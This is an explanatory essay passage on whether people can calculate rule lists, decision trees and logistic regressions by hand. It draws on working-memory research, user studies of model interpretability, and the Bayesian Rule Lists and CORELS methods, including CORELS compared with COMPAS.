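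Later estimates of the limit are lower. Nelson Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) puts it at three to five chunks and treats Miller's seven as a rough, partly rhetorical estimate. Some psychologists still defend six or seven. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, think the two camps may partly be counting different things. They compared two standard memory tests and concluded that when people do the one that involves remembering coloured squares, they use one unit of capacity for the operation they are carrying out. If that also holds for arithmetic, a person with room for four chunks has three left for the numbers.

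The invented regression would use these up almost at once. After the age term, the running total is 0.63 − 1.034 = −0.404. The person has to remember three digits and a minus sign while they find their place in the formula, multiply 0.21 by 3 and add the result. If they lose the total, they have to start again. To multiply 47 by 22 earlier, they had to hold one partial product while working out the other. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024) reports that carrying and borrowing put an extra load on both the inner speech people use to hold numbers and their control of attention.

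A reader can work through a rule list without keeping a running total. Once a line fails, they can forget it, because their place in the list shows which lines have failed. A reader on line 3, for example, knows that lines 1 and 2 failed. At most, they have to remember that the first part of the current line was true while they check the rest.

The points table does need a running total, but the total always ends between −1 and 4, so a person could keep count on their fingers.

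### A formal model of mental calculation

Computer scientists interested in passwords have tried to state exactly what a person can work out unaided. If people could calculate a different password for each website from a memorised secret, they would not need to write any passwords down. *The Complexity of Human Computation* (Blum and Vempala, 2017) describes a person as a simple computer with two memories. The long-term memory is practically unlimited but slow to fill, so the person may only read from it during a calculation. The short-term memory is fast and holds just two or three chunks. The person goes through the input from left to right, one item at a time.

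The work in a calculation is the number of steps it takes, where each step is a read from long-term memory or a read from or write to short-term memory. Adding two single digits takes one step for each digit it produces. So 4 + 3 takes one step, and 4 + 9 takes two if the person first gets 13 and then keeps only the 3.

Blum and Vempala insist on actual step counts because people can only cope with short inputs. Computer scientists normally look at how fast the work grows with input length, and they regard exponential growth as hopeless. But for any input length x up to 25, a method that takes 10^(x/10) steps is quicker than one that takes 10(x + 10), even though the first grows exponentially and the second linearly. Predictive models also have to be compared at their actual sizes.

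Two of their password methods differ in much the same way as a rule list and a linear model. Both start from a memorised code that turns letters into digits. In their example, each letter becomes the last digit of its position in the alphabet, so GMAIL becomes 7, 3, 1, 9, 2. The simpler method is to type each digit as it comes, which gives 73192. It uses two chunks, one for the place in the word and one for the current digit, which the person can forget after typing it. The other method is to add the digits and keep only the last digit of the total, which gives 2. This takes three chunks, because the person also has to remember the running total.

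Blum and Vempala allow at most three chunks and prefer two. A running total therefore reaches the limit even when it never has more than one digit. By that standard, the invented regression, with totals like −0.404, is far too much for anyone to do in their head. A reader going down a printed rule list needs only two chunks, their place in the list and the fact they are checking.

Blum and Vempala also point out that, in their model, a person may be able to calculate each of two functions separately but not one after the other, because they have nowhere to store the first result. This makes the sigmoid in logistic regression harder than just one more step, since it has to be applied to the result of a weighted sum. To use the series for the exponential, the person would have to remember 0.606 while working out its square, cube and fourth power.

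*Towards Human Computable Passwords* (2014), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Blocki, Blum and colleagues, conjectured that a trained person needs about a second per operation. Its evidence was that the first author, after some practice, could do nine operations in 7.5 seconds. Recalling five memorised digits and adding them up takes nine operations. By their count, it also takes three slots in memory, for the total, the next digit and the operation itself. The slot for the operation is close to what Morra and colleagues later found in their experiments.

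Samadi, Vempala and Kalai (2017), in *Usability of Humanly Computable Passwords*, later taught two password methods to online workers and tested the workers several times over a month. With the better method, a memorised code for 20 letters, people took a median of 2.9 seconds per character and got 98% of passwords right within three tries. That speed is roughly consistent with Blum and Vempala's count of three steps to replace one letter, at half a second to a second each. But both methods replace letters one at a time without keeping a running total, so the results provide little evidence about the memory limit, which is the part of the model that matters most for comparing rule lists with regressions.

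Blum and Vempala suggest extending their model to a person who has a pencil but no eraser and can read back what they have written. Such a person can write down −0.404 instead of keeping it in their head. They can therefore calculate the regression on paper, and the main difficulty is that it is slow.

### When the rule list is more work

So far the rule list has taken less work, but it had only three rules, while the regression had decimal weights. A rule list can be longer, and a regression's weights can be whole numbers.

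Another invented example is a linear model with two inputs. It multiplies the number of prior arrests by 3, subtracts the years since the last arrest, and predicts yes if the result is positive. If the man was last arrested two years ago, he scores 9 − 2 = 7, so the answer is yes. Working this out takes three reads, a multiplication, a subtraction and a comparison, or about 7 seconds at Bettman and colleagues' rates. Most people could do it in their head because they only have to remember the 9.

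Now suppose the alternative is a list of twenty rules, each with a single condition on one of two facts. Each rule that fails requires a read, a comparison and an elimination, which take about 3 seconds in all. If a case matches none of the rules, the person calculating has to go through all twenty to reach the default prediction, which takes a little over a minute. This is about nine times as long as the two-input linear model takes, and twice as long as the yes-or-no answer from the invented regression. At these rates, the regression is faster than a list of single-condition rules once more than about ten rules fail.

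The long list still requires little memory. A reader interrupted at line 14 can keep a finger on the page and carry on later, while someone interrupted halfway through a mental sum may have to start again. Someone with nothing to write on could therefore manage a long rule list but not a much shorter calculation. With paper to write on, this advantage mostly disappears, and the long list is slower.

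As with the *Titanic* list, the amount of work depends on the case. On the CORELS list, classifying a 19-year-old man takes one line and about 5 seconds. The slowest case, at about 14 seconds, is a 19-year-old woman with no more than three priors. She meets the age condition in line 1 but not the sex condition, and then doesn't match line 2 or line 3.

The length of a list can therefore be a poor guide to the work it takes. If each line of the twenty-rule list settles half of the cases that reach it, the average case takes about two lines. If the cases are spread evenly over the lines, the average is about ten lines and half a minute, roughly the same as the invented regression. That average matters to somebody who scores hundreds of people, but a prisoner checking his own result has to work down the list to the line that settles his case.

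## Do people calculate trees and rules more reliably than logistic regressions?

In the largest experiment on the question, reported in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, 77% of participants calculated a decision tree correctly and 64% a logistic regression, even though they could use a calculator. The experiment did not test rule lists. A short rule list takes fewer steps than a logistic regression, but that does not prove that people make fewer mistakes with it. Later experiments help explain why people struggle with logistic regression, and one from 2026 found that people sometimes do better with a list of weights than with rules.

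### Trees, regressions and small neural networks

The researchers recruited 1,000 people online, all with at least a high-school education, and paid each $3.50. Every participant worked with a tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. The data were artificial, with two, three or five inputs per case. The inputs were named with letters, so outside knowledge could not help. Each model's output was either yes or no.

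For each model, participants first calculated the output for one case. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked what the model would now predict. Participants could see their earlier working for the regression and the network but had no boxes for redoing the calculation.

Participants received the tree as a flow chart and the regression as a worksheet, on which they multiplied each input by its weight, added the products and a constant, and applied the sigmoid function to the total. The neural network had the same kind of worksheet for each unit, with one page per layer.

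The researchers analysed the answers of 930 people, who had passed a simple addition check and said at the end that they had really tried. This is how many got each task right:

| | Tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Changed case | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both cases | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

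The raw scores understate the gap between trees and regressions, because someone who guessed would be right half the time. If everyone either worked out the answer to the first case or tossed a coin, then a score of 64% correct for regressions means that about 27% worked it out and half of the rest guessed correctly. The same calculation for trees gives 54%, or twice as many people. Participants also made small mistakes that didn't change their answers, so these figures are only a rough guide.

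People calculated trees more accurately than regressions on both tasks, by far more than chance could explain. On the first task, they did slightly better with the regression than with the neural network, but the difference was small enough to be chance, which makes it harder to call only the regression interpretable. The researchers suggest that people did about equally well with the two because the worksheets were so similar. The network did take much longer, in some cases over half an hour. When an input changed, people did better than guessing with the regression but not with the network.

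### Counting the computer's operations

The researchers also wanted a single measure that would predict mistakes for any type of model. They chose the runtime operation count, the number of operations a computer carries out when it runs the model on a particular case. They measured it by rewriting the prediction code for each type of model in plain Python and counting every arithmetic and true-or-false operation as the program ran.

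At each test on a path through a tree, the computer performs three operations, looking up a value, checking whether it has reached a leaf, and comparing the value with the threshold. The leaf adds two more, so a path with d tests takes 3d + 2 operations, which is 17 for five tests and 32 for ten. The count for a tree therefore depends on the path a case follows, while a regression takes the same number of operations for every case because the computer always goes through all the weights.

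Before the experiment, the researchers registered their predictions that people would take longer and make more mistakes as the count rose. People did take longer on both tasks, most clearly when they calculated the output for the first case. Mistakes clearly rose with the count among trees, but did not rise with it among regressions or among networks.

The researchers suggest that the regressions may not have differed enough in size to show a trend. They also suggest that some people may never have understood the task, and that their errors hid the effect. The operation count may also be a poor measure of difficulty, because it gives a multiplication the same weight as a comparison, although Bettman and colleagues' participants took far longer to multiply than to compare. It also ignores how awkward the numbers are, so 0.047 × 22 counts as one operation, just like 2 × 3.

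People consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which led the researchers to suggest a limit of about 100 operations. But only neural networks required that many. A tree would need a path of 33 tests to exceed 100 operations, and nobody knows whether people would also fail on such a tree.

### An unnecessary sigmoid and a helpful search engine

The worksheet made the regression harder than it had to be. Participants only had to answer yes or no, so the sign of the total would have been enough, but the instructions told them to calculate 1/(1 + 2.7^−total) and compare the result with 0.5. In the paper's example worksheet, the total is about −68. A participant who followed the instructions had to raise 2.7 to the 68th power, which gives a number with thirty digits, even though the negative total already meant that the answer was no.

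The instructions suggested typing this formula into a search engine, which would return a very small number in scientific notation. Some participants may not have recognised it as less than 0.5. The tree had no step like this, so part of its advantage may come from the worksheet rather than the type of model.

Participants who used the search engine as a calculator for the last step could also use it for the multiplications. Without it, they would probably have done worse on the regression. The unnecessary step made the regression harder to calculate and the search engine made it easier, and the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

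The trees were not unusually easy. The paper's example tree has only two inputs, but one illustrated case goes through ten tests. However, a fault in the survey software forced the researchers to exclude two of the eight cases for the tree on one data set.

It is less clear whether the result applies to rule lists. Since a rule list is a one-sided tree, a person makes the same comparisons with either. But a tree drawn as a flow chart shows the reader where to go next, while someone reading a list has to work out whether each line applies before moving down.

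### Why log-odds are hard to read

People often want to know how much a change in one input would alter a prediction. With logistic regression, working this out is harder than getting a yes or no, as Dervovic and colleagues show with an example about two people.

Alice has a risk of 10% and Bob has a risk of 25%. The model counts anyone at 50% or above as high-risk. Both learn that a certain input has a weight of 1.61, and they want to know what will happen if that input goes up by one. The textbook answer is that their odds will be multiplied by e^1.61, which is about 5. To turn this into a probability, each of them has to do three more calculations:

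1. Convert the current risk to odds. Alice's are 0.1/0.9 = 0.111 and Bob's are 0.25/0.75 = 0.333.
2. Multiply by 5, which gives 0.556 for Alice and 1.667 for Bob.
3. Convert back to a probability. Alice's is 0.556/1.556 = 0.357 and Bob's is 1.667/2.667 = 0.625.

The same weight adds about 26 percentage points to Alice's risk and 37.5 to Bob's, and only Bob becomes high-risk. Neither could have seen this from the weight alone.

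Von Hippel, in 2015, and Naftali Harris, in a 2017 piece called "Logistic regression isn't interpretable", had already made a similar complaint. Dervovic and colleagues cite both for the view that experts find odds unwieldy and that other people can hardly reason with odds at all when they care about probabilities. They also cite von Hippel for the point that ordinary linear regression sometimes classifies cases about as well as logistic regression. In a linear regression, a weight of 0.1 adds ten percentage points to everyone's risk. Statisticians usually advise against using linear regression for yes-or-no outcomes because it is sensitive to extreme cases and can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1.

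The complaint applies only to people who need probabilities. In log-odds, the weight has the same effect on everyone, adding 1.61 to both Alice's total and Bob's. Someone who knows both totals and the threshold can see at once which total will cross it.

### A test on people who build models

Dervovic et al. tested the problem on their colleagues who work on AI at the bank JPMorgan Chase. They sent a questionnaire to 101 people, and 46 responded. The analysis covers the 36 who completed the training examples and answered enough of the questions.

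In each of six scenarios, participants saw the weights of two models with two inputs each, a logistic regression and a version of it with a straight line in place of the sigmoid. They also saw a case, both models' outputs for it, and a change to one of the inputs. They had to say whether each output would go up or down, and choose the approximate size of the change from 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or "don't know".

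People got the direction of the change right slightly more often with the straight-line model than with the logistic regression (95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates: 3 to 16 percentage points). A small gap makes sense because a positive weight pushes the output up in both models. The gap was much larger for the size of the change, with an interval of 23 to 50 points. For the logistic regression, the most common answer was "don't know", and few people chose the right size.

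The paper concludes that skilled people cannot reliably use the weights of a small logistic regression to reproduce what it does. But the researchers never told participants that one of the models was a logistic regression, to avoid creating expectations. Participants had to infer the formula from three training examples, and a straight line is the easiest pattern to spot. A test of simulatability would have given them the formula as well as the weights. The study is better evidence about what happens when a lender publishes only its model's weights and applicants have to work out the formula themselves.

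Even so, the participants built models for a living, and many must have used logistic regression. A loan applicant would be unlikely to do better. In an earlier study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also asked people to predict the output of small linear models, but without a sigmoid.

A survey about mathematical formulas suggests how much a function like the sigmoid adds to the difficulty. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 334 responses from students, academics and people on social media. Each person answered eight multiple-choice questions about what a formula would produce or how it would behave. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by how confident people were, and fitted an equation to predict this score, as a percentage, from the features of the formula:

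score = 79.1 − 0.2 × (number of symbols) − 0.5 × (operations) − 3.4 × (non-arithmetic operations) − 4.5 × (non-arithmetic operations directly inside one another)

Here the symbols are the variables, constants and operations. An addition or multiplication lowers the score by a total of 0.7 because it counts as both a symbol and an operation. A non-arithmetic operation, such as a cosine, lowers it by 4.1, about six times as much.

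This equation gives the weighted sum in the invented regression about re-arrest a score of 73.5. Adding the sigmoid, and counting its power as non-arithmetic, lowers the score to 67.4. The drop is small for a step that hardly anyone can do in their head, but the survey was easier than a real calculation. People chose from four answers, and the constants were whole numbers up to ten or multiples of π. In one sample question, the cosine is almost exactly −1. The equation also fits the answers only loosely, with an average error of 26%.

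### Replacing the curve with a straight line

Dervovic and colleagues propose the straight-line model in their study as a remedy and call it a linearised additive model. It is built from a finished logistic regression and needs no new training. To get a probability, a person divides the log-odds by about 5.2 and adds 0.5, then treats any result below 0 as 0 and any result above 1 as 1. The researchers proved that this approximation has the smallest squared error of all those made of three straight pieces.

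A designer can divide every weight by 5.2 in advance, so that each one gives a change in probability. Alice and Bob's weight of 1.61 becomes 0.31, so one more unit adds 31 percentage points to either person's risk. The paper therefore gives Alice's risk as rising from 10% to 41% and Bob's from 25% to 56%. These figures are slightly off because the straight line also changes their starting points, to about 8% and 29%. They would end at 39% and 60%, which still puts only Bob in the high-risk group.

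Replacing the sigmoid with a straight line removes the exponential that makes logistic regression so hard to do by hand. The man in the earlier example had log-odds of 0.606, so the line gives 0.5 + 0.606/5.2 = 0.617, while the sigmoid gives 0.647. For probabilities above one half, the line is at first too low, by up to 4 percentage points, and then too high, by up to 7 points where it reaches 100%. Below one half, the errors are reversed. A person still has to multiply and add decimals, but no longer needs a calculator with an exponential key.

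On public data about loans and bankruptcies, the change barely affected how well the models ranked people. The estimated loss in AUC was 0.000 for a simple logistic regression and 0.003 for more elaborate models. This is expected because a straight line that slopes upwards keeps everyone in the same order, except for people who become tied at 0 or 1.

The method does badly at the ends of the scale. It turns any risk below about 7% into 0 and any risk above about 93% into 1. On data from Lending Club, an American loan company, about 80% of the predictions from the more elaborate models became 0 or 1. The method would also be useless for many medical risks. For example, it would turn the 4.0% stroke risk of a patient with a CHADS₂ score of 2 into 0.

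Dervovic and colleagues suggest stopping the line just short of 0 and 1, or making it less steep so that it reaches them later. Stopping it short would avoid false certainty but still give everyone below 7% the same number. Making it less steep would worsen the approximation elsewhere. For a rare outcome, a short printed table of probabilities would be safer than either.

### Rules against weights

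*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of rules against weighted sums, and neither did better. In the experiment, 340 people predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms, using up to six facts about each one. One group had a small decision tree, another had a list of weights, and a third switched between the two. In some trials the researchers hid the tree or the weights, so people had to rely on memory.

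People classifying mushrooms were right 78.7% of the time when they could see the tree and 65.6% when they could see the weights. For wine, the researchers report no clear difference. They think the tree did better on mushrooms partly because it was slightly smaller and because a weighted sum fit the mushroom data less well.

When the researchers hid the tree, accuracy fell to 63.9% on both wine and mushrooms. People who had seen the logistic regression's weights stayed about as accurate once the weights were hidden, and on wine they reached 72.3%, well above the people who had to remember a tree.

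People forgot which test came next or mixed up the thresholds, even though the trees had only two or three tests on each path. This is a problem for the idea that a doctor could memorize a set of rules. But a doctor who used the same tree every day would presumably remember it better than someone who had known it for less than an hour.

People may have remembered the weights better because they remembered them in less detail. In a preliminary study, the researchers asked 24 students to think aloud. Some multiplied and added approximately, ignoring the small terms. Others did no arithmetic and noted only which inputs were high and which way each one moved the answer. One student said that "the exact math involved is too complicated for me" and found it hard to decide when the total was close to zero. In the main experiment, having six weights rather than three made no significant difference,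 which also suggests that many people were not doing the whole sum.

The researchers then asked people to change one input so that the network would give the opposite answer. For wine, people succeeded 43.6% of the time in the weights group and 26.8% in the tree group. For mushrooms, the groups did not differ significantly. A prisoner who wants to know how to lower a risk score faces a similar problem. With a weighted sum, he can work out how much to change a factor within his control by dividing the points he needs to lose by its weight, but with a tree, changing one answer may send him down a different branch, where other tests apply.

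The experiment differs from a test of hand calculation in several ways. People were predicting a neural network's output, and the researchers chose the cases so that the tree or the weights agreed with the network 90% of the time. Someone who followed the tree perfectly would therefore score 90%. People using the weights didn't have to calculate a sigmoid, because only the sign of the total mattered. The researchers also turned away 300 people who failed a comprehension check, nearly half of those who took it, so the results describe people who had shown they could follow instructions.

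### Tables, sets and lists

The layout of rules also seems to affect how well people use them. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues had people with little experience of such models judge credit applications using decision tables, trees and written rules. A decision table lists combinations of conditions in a grid, with the answer for each. The participants preferred the tables and answered more accurately with them than with the other formats, according to Lage, Chen and colleagues in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019).

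Lakkaraju and colleagues compared rule lists with decision sets in 2016. A decision set is a collection of if-then rules with no "otherwise" between them, so the reader can go straight to any rule that fits. The researchers gave 47 Stanford students either a set or a list for diagnosing diseases. The students described in writing the typical patients with a disease and judged whether a few symptoms were enough to be sure of a diagnosis. Lage and colleagues report that people were faster and more accurate with the decision sets.

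This result is weak evidence of how well people calculate predictions. A person can calculate a prediction from a rule list by starting at the top and stopping at the first line that fits, without considering how the lines interact. But to understand what line 8 implies about patients in general, they have to remember that it applies only to patients not covered by the first seven lines. Lakkaraju and colleagues counted these hidden conditions and found an average of 8.5 conditions per rule in the list and 3.2 in the set. The two models also came from different programs and contained different rules, so the layout may not explain the whole difference.

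Lage and colleagues studied what slows people down when they read a decision set. They wrote rules about which foods or medicines would suit imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. They recruited 900 people and kept 367, dropping most of the others because they failed the practice questions.

Each extra line in Lage and colleagues' decision set added only about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, whereas Bettman and colleagues' timings imply about three seconds for each rule that fails. Readers of a decision set can be quicker because they can scan for the words they need, which Lage and colleagues had printed in colour. Readers of a rule list would also have to check that no earlier line applied.

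New concepts slowed people down much more, by about six seconds each. In an example from *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, the first line defines "windy" as checking the news or coughing, and a later rule uses the word. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the conditions in full each time, though Lage and colleagues had expected defining new concepts to help.

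*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the conference paper from the same project, ranks new concepts as the biggest burden, followed by the size of the model and then by repeated terms. A rule list with a few long conditions may therefore be quicker to use than one that defines its own terms. This is compatible with Miller's finding that people remember more when they group information into chunks, because Miller was writing about familiar units, and a word that someone learned half a minute ago is not familiar yet.

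None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed. The type of question did affect it. People made more mistakes, and took 9 to 21 seconds longer, when they had to say whether a change to one input would make a recommendation right or wrong than when they had to work out what the rules recommended.

### What people say they prefer

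Other studies have asked people which models they find easier, but have not always tested whether people can use them. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 34 people rated tree-based controllers for vehicles and robots as easier to simulate than neural networks. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, participants preferred decision trees to explanations based on probabilities, but the researchers note that they did not establish whether the trees improved understanding.

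In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) derived all their formats from the same model, which avoided a weakness of many comparisons. They began with an equation for predicting loan defaults or fraud and turned it into a plain-language rule, a points table and a count of warning signs. People found the simpler versions more readable, but finance professionals and AI researchers preferred different formats.

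People's ratings of how easy a model is to use are weak evidence of how well they can calculate with it. In Dervovic and colleagues' study, people did far better with the straight-line model than with the logistic regression, but the most common answer was that neither was easy to use. Only one person preferred the logistic regression.

### No direct test of rule lists

No published experiment seems to have compared how often people calculate rule lists and logistic regressions correctly. Bin Rawshan and colleagues leave rule lists to future work. They note that one could convert lists and trees into the same logical form, but that this would ignore differences in how hard they are to read.

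*Interpreting Predictive Models*, which describes a method for summarising a complicated model as a decision tree, includes a user study in which people reasoned better about the trees than about rule lists. If that also holds for calculating a single prediction, rule lists would have a smaller lead over logistic regression than trees do. People would probably still calculate a list of three or four lines more reliably than a logistic regression, since the list requires no arithmetic and they can see all of it at once. For a list of twenty lines, the evidence doesn't support a confident prediction either way.

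The result of a direct test would also depend on what kind of answer participants had to give. If they needed only a yes or no, they could skip the sigmoid, and the regression might do better than it did in 2019. If they had to give a probability without using a calculator, most would probably fail with the regression, while those with a rule list could read it from the rule that applied.

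## How well do short rule lists predict, and what can they not express?

A rule list of a few lines has predicted almost as well as much larger models in several medical and legal tests, but clearly worse in others. The result depends partly on whether any short list fits the problem and partly on whether the program finds it. Older programs usually built a list or tree one step at a time and never reconsidered an early choice. Two newer methods, Bayesian Rule Lists and CORELS, compare whole lists.

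### Bayesian Rule Lists

Letham and colleagues wanted to replace the CHADS₂ stroke score with a rule list that was about as simple but more accurate. They used insurance claims from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The data covered 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, of whom 1,786 (14%) had a stroke within a year of diagnosis. The program's inputs were each patient's age and sex, and which of 4,146 drugs and conditions were already on their record.

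It builds a list in four steps:

1. It collects candidate conditions. In the stroke study, a candidate was a single fact or two facts joined by "and", and it had to be common enough to apply to at least 10% of patients. This left about 2,200 candidates.
2. It gives every possible list a starting probability, called a prior, which favours few rules and short conditions. The researchers set the prior to expect about three rules with one fact each.
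3. It measures how well a list fits the records. Each patient goes to the first rule that applies, and the share of those patients who had a stroke becomes the rule's risk, after the program adds one imaginary patient with a stroke and one without. A rule that catches 98 patients, 20 of whom had strokes, therefore gets a risk of 21/100, or 21%.
4. It searches by adding, removing and moving rules at random. It tends to accept changes that improve the combination of prior and fit, but sometimes accepts a worse list so that it doesn't get stuck. The more probable a list is, the more often it turns up.

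The search produces a large collection of plausible lists, and a doctor needs only one. The single most probable list would often be too short. There are far fewer short lists than long ones, so each short list gets a bigger share of the prior. The researchers instead worked out the average length of the lists in the collection and the average number of facts per condition, and took the most probable list of about that size. One of the results was:

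1. Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60: 58.9% risk of a stroke within a year.
2. Otherwise, cerebrovascular disorder (which indicates an earlier stroke): 47.8%.
3. Otherwise, an earlier "mini-stroke": 23.8%.
4. Otherwise, a narrowed or blocked carotid artery without tissue death: 15.8%.
5. Otherwise, an altered state of consciousness, and over 60: 16.0%.
6. Otherwise, aged 70 or under: 4.6%.
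7. Everyone else: 8.7%.

The researchers split the patients into five groups and tested each group on models built from the other four. They also repeated the whole exercise for women and men separately. These are the average AUCs:

| Model | All patients | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART (a standard tree program from 1984) | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.581 |
| CHADS₂ score | 0.721 | 0.717 | 0.730 |
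| Single rule list | 0.756 | 0.747 | 0.738 |
| Logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.755 | 0.739 |
| Random forest | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.773 |
| Average of many rule lists | 0.775 | 0.765 | 0.778 |

Out of 1,000 pairs of patients, one with a stroke and one without, the logistic regression puts about 11 more in the right order than the rule list does. That difference is about as big as the variation between the five test groups. The list's lead over CHADS₂ is larger, but CHADS₂ was at a disadvantage because its five items were fixed in advance, while the program that built the list chose from thousands of facts and learned from patients in the same database.

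The last row shows how much predictive performance is lost by keeping only one list. Averaging the predictions of all the lists in the collection matched the random forest and improved on the single list by 0.019 for all patients and 0.040 for men. Part of this gain may come from finer distinctions, since a seven-line list can give only seven different risks and leaves many patients tied. But nobody can read thousands of lists at once, and Letham and colleagues say the averaged result is no longer interpretable.

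A person couldn't have calculated the logistic regression in this test by hand either. It could use thousands of inputs, so its AUC doesn't measure how well a regression with seven inputs would have predicted.

### CORELS and its proof

Bayesian Rule Lists finds good lists but can't show that it has found the best one. CORELS can, for a simpler definition of "best". Angelino and colleagues give each list a score, where lower is better:

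score = share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The designer chooses λ (lambda), the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.005, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 0.5% of the cases, or about 31 of the 6,217 people in each Florida training set.

The 122 candidate conditions in the Florida data can form about 5 × 10²⁰ lists of up to ten rules, and a laptop would need about 21 million years to check them all. CORELS examined 28 million lists and finished in about 36 seconds. It can skip the rest because later rules cannot change the prediction for a case that an earlier rule has already covered, so they cannot correct mistakes made by the opening rules.

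Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33% of cases, for a score of 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. The program then tests two opening rules that together already misclassify 35% of all cases. Any list that begins with these rules will score at least 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37, so the program discards all such lists without checking them. This technique is called branch and bound.

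Another shortcut uses people whose records are identical but whose outcomes differ. Every list must make the same prediction for them and so get some of them wrong, which raises the lowest score that any unfinished list could reach. Without this shortcut, the Florida search ran out of memory after more than two hours.

When no openings are left to check, the program has proved that its list has the lowest possible score. The proof applies only to the training data, the chosen candidates and the chosen λ. A different list might predict better for new people, and so might a different kind of model. But if the program's list is inaccurate even on the training data, a better search for short lists with the same candidates and λ won't help.

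### CORELS against COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues used CORELS to predict which of 6,907 people in Broward County would face a new charge within two years. The lists it produced were like the three-rule list worked through earlier. These people already had COMPAS scores, so the researchers could compare the two methods, counting a COMPAS score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of a new charge. On people not used to build the lists, CORELS was right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0%.

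The researchers also tried logistic regression, random forests and six other methods on the same data, and found no statistically significant differences. Even a list with only two rules did about as well as COMPAS. This list predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three priors, and for anyone under 25 with two or three.

This is good evidence that COMPAS's 137 questions add little for this purpose, but none of these models is very accurate. About 46% of the people faced a new charge, so predicting "no" for everyone would have been right about 54% of the time. The comparison also favours CORELS a little, because it was trained on people from the same county and because turning COMPAS's ten-point scale into a yes or no loses some information.

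Like COMPAS, the rule lists wrongly predicted new charges for black defendants more often than for white defendants. The lists don't use race, and Angelino and colleagues suggest that the pattern could arise because the black defendants in the data were on average younger and had more past crimes (4.4, against 2.6 for white defendants). Nobody outside the company that makes COMPAS can check whether the same explanation holds for its predictions.

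Dressel and Farid later got similar accuracy from a logistic regression that used only age and prior convictions. Angelino and colleagues object that this regression "requires a calculator", which invites mistakes. So the argument for the rule list on this problem is entirely that it is easier to use.

In a second test, CORELS did better than a points rule that other researchers had proposed for the New York police. Officers would add 3 points if they had stopped someone because of a suspicious object, 1 for a suspicious bulge and 1 for the sights and sounds of criminal activity, and search the person if the total reached a threshold. With the threshold at 1 point, the rule selected over 30% of stops. The CORELS lists selected well under 25%, and the best of them found about as many of the weapons. The points rule was at a disadvantage because it didn't use the location of the stop, as some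 of the lists did, and because its small whole numbers allowed only a few thresholds. None of those thresholds balanced the number of searches against the weapons found as well as the lists did.

### Must a readable model be less accurate?

In 2018, Rudin argued that a model people can understand need not predict less well, as many researchers assume it will, at least for data with meaningful inputs such as age or number of arrests. One of her examples is a competition in which FICO asked entrants to build a complicated model of loan defaults and then explain it. One team won a prize for building an interpretable model instead, and the two approaches were equally accurate.

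She also has a theoretical argument, which starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman. He noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. Breiman nevertheless believed that accurate models usually had to be complicated. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that his own observation counts against this:

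1. Chance plays a large part in outcomes such as re-arrest. A complicated model tends to fit accidents in the training data, and then does worse on new cases.
2. Analysts therefore have to restrict themselves to simpler models, and many of these turn out to be about equally good.
3. If there are many different good models, some of them probably have a still simpler model close by that gives nearly the same predictions.
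4. So at least one simple model is probably about as accurate as the best complicated one.

Vidal and Ferry (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that if many models are equally accurate, people can choose among them on other grounds, such as simplicity.

The argument applies only to outcomes that depend heavily on chance. Rudin accepts that huge neural networks do best at recognising images, where there is little randomness because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair.

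Step 3 is the weak point. It assumes that simple models can come close to complicated ones, which depends on what the simple models can express. If all the good models for a disease work by counting risk factors, there may be thousands of them and still no short rule list that comes close. The argument also doesn't establish how small the simple model will be.

Rudin uses "simple" fairly broadly, for any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. This includes trees that a program has optimised as a whole and generalised additive models, which add up curves. She calls plain logistic regression and CART trees "overly simplistic" and agrees that they often predict less well. Her claim could therefore be true even if a logistic regression or a three-line rule list is considerably less accurate.

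A readable model may also help people find errors in the data, a benefit that comparisons on a fixed dataset can't measure. Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, where complicated methods did no better than logistic regression. Because the engineers could understand the regression, they could point out problems in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions. Rudin reports that the choice of algorithm made a difference of at most 1%, much less than the gain from better data. However, the readable model in this case was a logistic regression, not a rule list.

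### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent medical studies support logistic regression more than short rules. In *Association and discriminative value of insulin resistance surrogate markers for aortic stiffness*, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.931 and XGBoost, which combines many small trees, had 0.938, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A single decision tree reached only 0.810, clearly worse than either.

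*Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviewed models that predict when removing a clot after a stroke won't help the patient. The regression models had an average AUC of 0.83, and the machine-learning models 0.81. The machine-learning results varied much more, from 0.65 to 0.98, which the reviewers attributed to small samples and overfitting. The averages come from different groups of patients, so they can be compared only roughly.

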